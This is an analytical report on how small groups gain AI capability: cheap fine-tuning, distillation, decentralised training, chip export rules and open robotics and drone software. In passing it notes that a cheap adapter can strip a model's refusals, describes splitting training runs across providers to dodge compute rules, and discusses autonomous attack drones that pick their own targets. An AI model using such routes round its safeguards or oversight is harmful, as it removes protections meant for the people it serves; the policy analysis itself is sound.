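A small team can train a much larger model if someone gives it the chips. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, has ten full-time staff. In August 2026 it began training a sparse model that has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The run uses 792 accelerators in 11 Nvidia racks and needs about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (虎嗅网, *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月*, 2026). That is about half the compute OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, and a server with eight H100s would need 27 years to complete the run.

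Marin publishes its code, data and failed experiments while training is still under way. Before the main run, the team trained four small models using about 1 per cent as much computing. These exposed an instability, which the team then fixed. Another group could copy the recipe and avoid some expensive mistakes.

A small group would still need the hardware. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing for Marin's run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Governments can also provide computing. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes work on training a sparse model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines in the European Union. Free software and published recipes let a few people run a large training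 job, but they still need a donor or public agency to agree to supply the computing.

### Fine-tuning a small part of a model

The adapters that small groups use to fine-tune large models are usually low-rank. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves each matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices:

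*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.78 per cent as many as *W*. The computer needs corrections and running averages only for these weights, so training no longer takes most of the extra memory it otherwise would. It also takes about a third less arithmetic, because the computer doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights.

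Users can quantise the frozen weights as well, so a 32-billion-weight model and a small adapter fit on a gaming card. Training that adapter on 10 million tokens would take roughly four and a half hours at the speeds assumed above and use less than a dollar's worth of electricity. Real runs are slower because the card has to keep converting the quantised weights back to higher precision, but a hobbyist can still do one overnight.

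Adapters work because many useful changes are simple compared with everything the model already knows. An adapter can teach a model a style or a file format, or train it to stop refusing requests. It is poorly suited to teaching a large new field, and it can't make a 32-billion-weight model as capable as one with a trillion weights.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can add more to a model than an adapter can, because the model learns from examples worked out by a stronger one. In the simplest form, a developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The answers often include the reasoning, so the developer's model trains on the steps as well as the result.

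A developer who has the teacher's weights can also use the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For each token, training then reduces

*L* = −Σ *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*) log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The student's score improves as its probabilities approach the teacher's. This gives it more information per example than a single answer would, since it also learns which other words would have been nearly as good.

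Distillation saves much less when training a model from scratch. The student model usually has to be fairly competent to begin with, so somebody must already have paid to train it. A small group can download such a model and distil into it in a few hours on a server.

Large developers seem to rely on distillation too. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026, but missed the date. One of the anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, closed developers can slow a competitor that needs a huge number of answers from their models. A hobbyist who needs a few thousand is much harder to spot, and nobody can stop someone from distilling an open-weight model on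 a private machine.

### Training over the internet

Small groups could combine the machines they have instead of waiting for a donor, but communication between the machines is the obstacle. In ordinary training on several machines, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and then exchanges corrections with the others before the next step. This exchange takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre. Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second, so one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) would take eight days. A full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which Epoch AI calculates would take 5,000 years.

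DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. All the machines start with the same weights *θ*. Each one trains alone for *H* steps and arrives at its own weights *θ<sub>m</sub>*. It then reports how far it has moved:

Δ<sub>*m*</sub> = *θ* − *θ<sub>m</sub>*

The system averages these movements and uses the result to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every machine copies the new weights and starts again. With *H* at 500, the machines communicate 500 times less often, and the DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality.

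The share of computing wasted grows with the number of machines, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the computing. Epoch AI estimates, by simple extrapolation, that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to get the same result.

#### What these runs have produced

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication between machines, to train INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in different places. Nous Research followed with the larger Consilience 40B, using another such method. The biggest run of this kind by March 2026 was Covenant-72B. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes that run and compares it with the others.

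| Model | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Where it trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Internet | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Internet | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | One company's cluster | 65.6% |

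Consilience did no better than guessing. Nous Research had treated it mainly as a demonstration, and announced a move "from provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Covenant-72B was an improvement, roughly matching LLaMA-2-70B, a respectable model when Meta released it in 2023, with a little over half the computing. Better training data probably explains some of that efficiency, and LLaMA-2-70B was still ahead on some other tests.

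Covenant's machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. To keep the messages small, each machine sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. Anyone could join without permission. A program checked whether each contribution made the model better at predicting text, and contributors earned rewards through a blockchain.

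Although the run was open to anyone, each contributor had to own or rent at least eight B200s, which is closer to a small data centre than a home computer. At most 20 contributors took part at once. They exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that could have cut them off. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that a network with no central point might leave nobody able to stop a dangerous run, but add that no training system had yet become fully decentralised.

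Gaming cards need a different approach because a large model won't fit on a single card. The company Pluralis splits a model's layers among machines and compresses the data passing between them by up to a hundredfold. It has trained a 7.5-billion-weight model this way with volunteers. The method suits larger models because doubling a layer's width doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

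Later stages of training are also easier to spread across locations. A model can improve by attempting many problems and learning from its better attempts, and machines can generate those attempts without constant contact. Prime Intellect coordinated over 800 machines to train the 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an Alibaba model. According to Kryś and colleagues, one comparison suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the Alibaba model, although spread-out training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 in one place. Nous Research had more success with Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-weight model trained over its network. According to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company also released a centrally trained version so that others can compare the two.

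#### How close this is to the largest runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing power as training the largest models. That computing power had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the leading companies. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubted that the groups doing it could collect enough chips this decade.

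The best precedent for training a model on volunteers' computers is Folding@home, which uses donated computing power to simulate proteins. Most of its machines weren't suited to training, but if they had been, the network at its peak could have done about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Paying contributors could attract more computing power. Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and those machines cost about $30 billion, enough to build a cluster for a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

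Covenant-72B is weak evidence that the fast growth has continued, because it used less than twice as much computing as Consilience. Infrequent synchronisation helps small groups to combine their machines, but the leading companies can adopt the same techniques, which may help a company with a dozen huge sites just as much. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns. The cluster spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work when it ran as a single system that could adjust to failures, and 86 per cent when it was split into 16 groups that didn't wait for one another. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites that would use 10 gigawatts of power.

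### Why governments try to control chips

Data and code are easy to copy, and skilled people can move abroad or change jobs. Chips are physical objects. Kryś and colleagues cite four properties that make large amounts of computing a convenient target for governments:

- **It is detectable.** The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 households, and a site that size is hard to hide.
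- **It is countable.** An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their speed and estimate what a cluster could train.
- **It is excludable.** A seller can refuse a buyer, and two people can't use the same chip at full speed at once.
- **It is concentrated.** Nvidia designs most leading accelerators, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

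Gaming cards have only some of these properties. They are easy to count in a warehouse, but shops have already sold millions, and a card in someone's home is hard to detect because it uses only about as much electricity as a small heater.

### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is intended to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

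Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned buyers.

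"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports the same figures.

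At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could repeat Marin's run in about three and a half months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take the same chips more than ten years. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing for research, fine-tuning and medium-sized models, but not enough to compete with the largest American models.

#### What it reportedly means for Moonshot

Moonshot depended on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3, according to reporting that KIberblick summarises. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times gives a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one type of Blackwell chip. At that price, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year, several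 times the new limit.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, anonymous sources told The Business Times. A company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to describe the damage as severe, but the cancelled deal suggests that the effect is real.

Longer gaps between releases would also increase the average capability lag. With releases every six months, the newest model is three months old on average, and with yearly releases it is six months old. The average lag would therefore grow by about three months if Moonshot were the only good source of open models. But Amazon is another source, and the rule doesn't restrict it. Its Ergo model was 177 days behind the best closed model in early December. American developers would therefore limit the delay if they keep publishing.

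Scarce chips can also push developers to find more efficient methods. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If outside tests confirm this, the chip controls will have limited the size of Z.ai's models more than their ability. Smaller models of the same quality would also be easier for everyone else to run.

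Chip shortages limit serving models at scale as well as training them. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). That was four months before the new rule. Moonshot lost customers, but people with the weights and their own server could keep using the model.

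### Three ways to support export rules

Export rules apply to shipments, so governments need other tools to find out where chips end up, who rents them and what they train.

#### Identity checks by cloud companies

A cloud company can ask who its customers are before renting them chips, as a bank does before opening an account. The American rule makes this necessary in practice, because a data centre operator can't tell whether a customer counts as Chinese without knowing who owns the customer. A shell company might still hide the owner.

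A customer could also split a run among several providers so that each sees only a small part, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Ten data centres with 750 H100s each could do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a year, or about a year and a half allowing for the efficiency lost by synchronising rarely. The American rule adds up the computing at "linked" data centres that share their work as a single system, but it's unclear whether ten unrelated companies' data centres would count if only the customer connected them. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to use the public consultation to raise the question of how the rule adds up sites.

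Providers could look for groups of machines that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but they would have to share information with one another. INTELLECT-1's machines communicated only every 38 minutes, and an evader could vary the timing. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this.

#### Checking where chips are

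Location verification would help a government find smuggled chips. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away.

Checking location by response time would expose a server that should be in Singapore but always responds slowly. It wouldn't show who was using a chip that had stayed in Singapore, so it does little about remote access. The owner could also disconnect the chip from the internet. A regulator would then have to treat a missing response as a reason for an inspection, which is practical for a few thousand data centres but not for millions of private owners.

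#### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply, such as reporting a model or testing it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, favor thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training and a regulator can check it afterwards. Thresholds also spare universities and small companies from these duties. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, since training compute is a rough guide to danger and better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given capability.

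Compute thresholds cover very little fine-tuning. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered fine-tuned versions of large models, but only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example took 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, five million times less. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover an enormous number of students and small businesses. Distillation causes a similar problem, because a simple count of the compute used to train the student model leaves out the compute used for the teacher model.

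### How the tools compare across the three budgets

| Tool | One gaming card | Eight-accelerator server | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Raise prices in restricted countries; little effect elsewhere | Can block official sales, but one server is easy to smuggle | Strong, because a buyer needs thousands of chips and years of supply |
| Cloud identity checks | No effect on an owner | Work only if providers check people who spend $22 an hour | Strong, unless a customer splits the work |
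| Location verification | Impractical | Could find a smuggled server that stays online | Strong against smuggling, weak against remote use |
| Compute thresholds | Out of reach | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take a century | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about three days |

These controls can help a government slow a rival state or learn which companies are training the most powerful models, but they do almost nothing to stop someone from removing the refusals from a model small enough to run on a home computer.

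The rented server is the most debatable case. Cloud companies could identify everyone who rents eight H100s, but they wouldn't know what those customers were doing, and fine-tuning can take as little as half an hour. Identity checks would help police investigate misuse more than they would prevent it, and a criminal could still look for a provider in a country that doesn't require them.

### What controlling gaming cards would take

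Governments can restrict exports of gaming cards. The United States did so in October 2023 with the RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card, and Nvidia introduced a slower version for China. Controlling what people do with cards at home is much harder. A government would have to register buyers, including second-hand buyers, and then either inspect their computers or require chips that block certain uses.

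Nvidia has tried something like the last of these. In 2021 it sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that turned the limiter off on one model, and by 2022 outsiders had found a way to bypass it completely. A limiter for AI would be harder to design, because games use the same kind of arithmetic to improve their graphics. It also wouldn't affect cards already sold, and people can run smaller models on ordinary processors.

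The case for restricting home computers would be stronger if gaming cards could train leading models. On the assumptions used here, 40,000 RTX 5090s would need a year to do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even with no time lost to communication. Nobody is known to have assembled close to that many for one training run. For now, such restrictions would mostly interfere with gaming, research and private use, and anyone determined enough could keep an old card.

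### What would change the picture

A model trained over the internet with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be strong evidence that chip controls were becoming less able to limit training, provided it performed nearly as well as a centrally trained model that used the same amount of compute. Consilience showed that a large run can still produce a useless model. The result would matter even more if the contributors were strangers with ordinary hardware and no single company could cut them off. If the compute used in such runs resumed growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in spring 2027 and 10<sup>26</sup> around the end of that year. Those dates look too early, given the slow growth from Consilience to Covenant-72B.

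A group could also surprise regulators without training a large model from scratch. It could download one and spread only the later training over many machines, which needs less communication between them. If most of a model's dangerous ability came from that later stage, neither a threshold based on the original training nor an export rule aimed at huge clusters would catch it. Regulators would learn more from tracking how much open models improve after release than from counting chips alone.

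## Robots and drones built from open software and cheap parts

Chip controls matter much less for robots than for language models, because a robot can work with very little computing power. One popular open model for controlling a small robot arm runs on a laptop. It has 52 million weights, less than a two-thousandth as many as the language model gpt-oss-120b.

Software used to be the bigger obstacle for small robotics groups, because someone had to write the programs to read the cameras, work out where things were, plan movements and drive the motors. Most of these programs are now available for free.

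### How ROS works

The Robot Operating System (ROS) splits a robot's software into separate programs called nodes, which exchange messages over named channels called topics. On a delivery robot, one node might publish pictures on a topic named "camera". A second node reads the pictures from that topic, detects people and obstacles, and publishes their positions on another topic. A third uses those positions to plan a route, and a fourth turns the route into wheel speeds.

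Each node depends only on the format of the messages it receives. A team can therefore swap in a node for a different camera, or someone else's mapping node, and keep the rest. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes two other ways for nodes to communicate. A service is a single request and reply, such as checking the battery level. An action is a longer job, such as driving to the kitchen, that sends back progress reports and can be cancelled by another node.

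ROS began in 2007 at Stanford University and Willow Garage, a private robotics lab in California. The first version suited research better than products. Its nodes found one another through a central program, so a fault in that program could disable the robot. This version also lost data over poor Wi-Fi and had no built-in security. In ROS 2, the nodes find one another directly, and designers can turn on encryption and restrict which nodes can communicate.

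ROS 2 has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use, change and redistribute it without contributing anything back. Open Robotics, which maintains it, doesn't track users and has to estimate their number from server logs. Its *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counts 984 million package downloads in 2025, 85 per cent more than in 2024. About 1.3 million internet addresses downloaded packages in October. The number of developers could be higher or lower, since a whole laboratory can share one address and one person can use several. Open Robotics' list of companies that use ROS had grown to 1,579.

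### Open autopilots

ArduPilot and PX4 are free autopilot programs for drones. ArduPilot grew out of a hobbyist community around 2009, and PX4 began at the Swiss university ETH Zurich a few years later. Many times a second, both estimate an aircraft's position and tilt from its sensors, compare them with the intended values, and adjust the motors to correct the difference. A builder can connect either one to the open-source robotics software ROS 2 and let another program choose where to fly.

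ArduPilot's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the modified code, while PX4's lets companies keep their changes secret. Neither licence forbids military use. ArduPilot's developers promise in their code of conduct not to knowingly help anyone turn its systems into weapons, but they have no way to withdraw the program from people who use it that way. Ukraine appears to have used it in its June 2025 attack on bombers at Russian airbases.

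### Computers small enough to ride along

A robot that has to react quickly, or that might lose its internet connection, needs its own computer. Nvidia's Jetson boards put a small accelerator, a processor and memory on one module. The newest entry-level board, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, runs AI models twice as fast as its predecessor, according to Nvidia. Its 8 GB of memory is a quarter of what an RTX 5090 gaming card has, so language models on such a board should trail the best ones by even more than models on a gaming card do.

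Prices rose sharply in July 2026, as Notebookcheck reported:

| Jetson product | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Nano module | $99 | $199 |
| Orin Nano Super developer kit | $249 | $399 |
| AGX Thor developer kit | $3,499 | $5,499 |

Nvidia gave no reason, but expensive memory is a likely one. In April it had moved up the retirement of several older modules because their memory had become scarce and expensive, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026). A member of the ROS forum complained in *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%* that students and hobbyists could not afford the boards at the new prices, and asked what else people were using. The poll options included AMD, Intel, Raspberry Pi and several Chinese chips.

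### Models that turn pictures into movements

LeRobot, a free library from Hugging Face, lets people teach a robot by example. A person moves one arm, the leader, by hand, and a second arm, the follower, copies it while the software records camera images and joint positions. A model then trains on the recordings until it produces similar movements from the images alone.

People also share their recordings. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had published over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, *LeRobot*, 2026). More than half of the datasets came from the cheap SO-100 and SO-101 arms.

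ACT, the small model mentioned above, learns one task from as few as 50 demonstrations but needs retraining whenever the conditions change. SmolVLA and π<sub>0</sub> are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as pictures, so one model can learn several tasks.

Copying people is harder than it sounds, because they don't always do a task the same way. If half the demonstrations go round the left of a cup and half go round the right, a model that learns the average will knock the cup over. SmolVLA and π<sub>0</sub> avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software blends a demonstrated series of movements *a* with random noise *ε*:

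*x<sub>t</sub>* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*ε*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The model takes the blend, the pictures and the instruction as input and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the real movement. To act, it starts with fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps. Cadene and colleagues used ten steps in their tests. Depending on the starting noise, the movement can go round either side of the cup, but it rarely goes through the middle.

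Those tests also measured memory and speed at full precision:

| Model | Weights | Memory on an RTX 4090 | Time on an RTX 4090 | Time on an A100 | Time on a 2021 laptop's processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 52 million | 0.2 GB | 5 ms | 14 ms | 182 ms |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 1.8 GB | 99 ms | 279 ms | 2 seconds |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 3.5 billion | 13.3 GB | 209 ms | 569 ms | Over 5 seconds |

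The RTX 4090, a gaming card, beat the A100, an older data-centre accelerator, on every model tested. Robot builders therefore have little reason to want the data-centre chips that export rules focus on.

Slow predictions can still be usable because each one covers a series of movements. Fifty movements at 30 a second last 1.7 seconds, so with SmolVLA running on the laptop's processor, the arm would pause for about a third of a second between series. The model can also run on another machine, such as one with a rented accelerator, and send movements to a cheap robot over a network.

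Reported success rates are respectable, but they come from simple tabletop tasks and do not show that a robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025, SmolVLA's developers reported an average success rate of 78 per cent at picking up, stacking and sorting cubes with a low-cost arm, compared with 52 per cent without earlier training on recordings shared by the public. Cadene and colleagues also cite a method in which the robot practises and a person steps in to correct it. Robots trained this way came close to perfect on some difficult tasks after one or two hours of practice.

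### Teaching an arm to pick up socks

A student team that wants a robot arm to pick socks off a table and drop them in a basket could build the SO-101. Hugging Face's *SO-101* gives a parts list, 3D-printing files and assembly instructions.

Published prices for the hardware vary with what they include. *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm* gives a minimum of $130 for an arm, while Cadene and colleagues put the parts at about €225. A kit for both arms, without the printed parts, cost $220 to $240 in May 2025, according to CNX Software's *SO-ARM101 open-source dual robotic arm kit works with Hugging Face’s LeRobot* (2025). In 2026, OpenELAB listed motors and electronics for the older SO-100 at €299 (*Seeed Studio SO-ARM100 Low-Cost AI Arm Servo Motor Kit for LeRobot*). The budget below allows for the higher price and assumes the students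 already own a laptop.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Motors and electronics for two arms | $350 |
| Printed parts | $50 |
| Two webcams and a lamp | $80 |
| Five hours of training on a rented H100 | $14 |
| **Total** | **$494** |

A Jetson Orin Nano Super would bring the total to nearly $900, but the team doesn't need one if the arm stays next to the laptop.

If each demonstration takes 30 seconds and putting the sock back takes another 30, recording fifty takes 50 minutes. Allowing for botched attempts, the students could finish in an afternoon. If the trained arm then succeeds with 80 per cent of socks, it will clear ten in a row about one time in ten. If it can notice a miss and try once more, it will succeed with 96 per cent of socks and clear all ten about two times in three. The students might have to record all the demonstrations again if they move the arm to a darker room.

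In 2005 the team could have downloaded some robot software. The Player project, started at the University of Southern California in 2000, let programs control a robot over a network, but Macenski and colleagues write that its design made code hard to reuse and parts hard to swap. Brian Gerkey, one of its founders, later directed open-source work at Willow Garage. The students would still have had to write much of the other code themselves, including code to recognise a sock by its colour or outline, work out the arm's joint angles, plan a path and choose where to grip. Cloth is especially hard to handle because it has no fixed shape. Even in 2010, a Berkeley team using a $400,000 ROS robot needed about 25 minutes to fold one towel.

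The 2005 team would also have needed a robot arm, probably an industrial one costing tens of thousands of dollars. Much of the saving therefore comes from cheap motors and printable designs, as well as free software.

### Cheap autonomy in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine provides by far the most evidence about cheap autonomous machines. Most of its small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone. In 2022, seven companies were making about 5,000 a year. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) gives 3 million, but counts only the drones the military expected to receive.

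Few of these drones had any AI at first. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, about one for every 200 built. These figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using one company's autonomous drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

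The AI in that drone only steers it over the last 500 metres, after a human pilot has flown it towards the target and selected the target. The drone can therefore keep going if jamming cuts the radio link, which is often when an ordinary drone misses.

#### How much it helps

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so forces could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025) gives a similar rate with AI, about 80 per cent, but puts the rate without it at 30 to 50 per cent, much higher than the CSIS figure.

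The savings depend heavily on the starting rate. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500. The company whose drone NPR saw sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's report on the CSIS study.

| Estimate | Cost per hit without AI | Cost per hit with a $100 module |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 15 per cent rising to 75 | $3,333 | $800 |
| Kirichenko, 40 per cent rising to 80 | $1,250 | $750 |

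The module cuts the cost of a hit by three-quarters on CSIS's figures and by two-fifths on Kirichenko's. Official totals allow a rough check on the starting hit rate. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports about 820,000 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video according to the defence minister. Dividing that by the 3 million drones the army received gives 27 per cent, which is between the two estimates. But this can't show which estimate is right, because some of the strikes came from bomber drones that fly many times, and the army won't have used every drone it received. CSIS's rates also come partly from people who make or use the systems.

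Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026) reports that the official count for 2026 had passed 800,000 by June. The ministry has an obvious interest in reporting high totals, and the count includes drones that people flew by hand the whole way. It is evidence that cheap drones matter a great deal, but not that autonomy is the reason.

Analysts also disagree about how much drones explain Ukraine's better results in 2026. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, gives much of the credit to air and ground robots, autonomy and swarming. An analyst in the Royal United Services Institute's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gives more credit to better coordination between drones, infantry and artillery. If this analyst is right, a small armed group that copied the drones would get much less from them than an army does.

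#### Machines that choose their own targets

CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield in its study of Ukraine. Its later study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used one since. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment for an operator to control them. The drones had also flown through jamming and picked targets on their own. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties. The wreckage is fairly strong evidence that nobody was steering, but it can't show how well the software distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

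#### How open the software is

Ukrainian engineers start with open-source vision software and existing models, then retrain small models on battlefield footage. Russian developers also adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use, according to CSIS.

Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their finished drones because the enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer. Developers can start with public code, but the footage, battlefield testing and final program stay private, so an amateur who downloads the same open tools is still far from having the same weapon.

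### Where control remains

Governments can't recall ROS or ArduPilot, so they have to regulate the physical machine. They can restrict its parts, set conditions for selling it, or limit where people use it.

Trade controls on drone parts have worked poorly in the war in Ukraine. CSIS identified 705 AI-supporting components in Russian drones, such as processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from US-based companies despite sanctions, and less than 9 per cent came from Chinese companies. Most were ordinary commercial electronics with many civilian uses. China banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine, but Ukraine's drone output still grew into the millions.

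Both countries had state money and strong reasons to find other suppliers. A small group has no state money or smuggling network, but it needs only a handful of parts, which it can often buy legally. Trade controls are better at limiting how many machines someone can build than at stopping them from building one. For example, carriers treat lithium batteries as dangerous goods, so bulk shipments attract attention, but power tools and electric bicycles use similar cells, and no government could sensibly ban those.

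Airspace rules apply to the flight itself. The United States and the European Union require many owners to register and many drones to broadcast their identity and position. Someone who builds a drone around an open autopilot can leave out the broadcast, just as someone can drive without number plates. The rule still helps because police can investigate a drone that isn't broadcasting without first proving what its pilot intended.

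Product-safety law mainly affects companies that sell robots. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. Manufacturers have good reason to comply because they have factories, importers and reputations to protect. An inspector will probably never see the students' sock-sorting arm, and the arm is too weak to do much harm.

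#### Compared with AI that stays on a computer

Physical machines are easier to control than software, mainly because every copy costs money. A criminal with a working fraud model can run it a thousand times for a few dollars. A thousand drones at $500 each cost half a million dollars, take up a warehouse and need people to prepare them. They also have to get near their targets, and they leave wreckage. Investigators could trace hundreds of parts in Russian drones to their makers.

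This advantage shrinks once people have the machines, because new software can make an old drone or robot more capable. Ukraine's guidance modules show how much a cheap add-on can change. A government may approve a machine for sale because it needs a skilled pilot, and an upgrade may remove that need a few years later.

### Whether hardware or software is the main barrier

A fairly simple test would show whether software or hardware is limiting a robot arm. A person steers the arm through a task while seeing only what its cameras see, and then a model attempts the same task with the same arm. If the person succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the model 78 per cent, better software could close most of the gap. If the person also fails, the arm or the cameras aren't good enough. Evaluators should repeat the test with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar rooms, where open models are likely to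 do worse.

Software looks like a larger barrier than hardware on the tasks that teams have already taught cheap robot arms. To record the demonstrations, a person must have completed each task by controlling the arm, so the hardware is capable of it. For heavy lifting, or work that needs a sense of touch, hardware could be the larger barrier.

The July 2026 Jetson price rise offers another test of whether hardware costs are holding hobbyists back. If they published fewer new robot projects afterwards, costs were a constraint, but if they carried on with other boards, costs weren't, at least at these prices. The comparison would have to account for the rapid growth in ROS and LeRobot before the increase.

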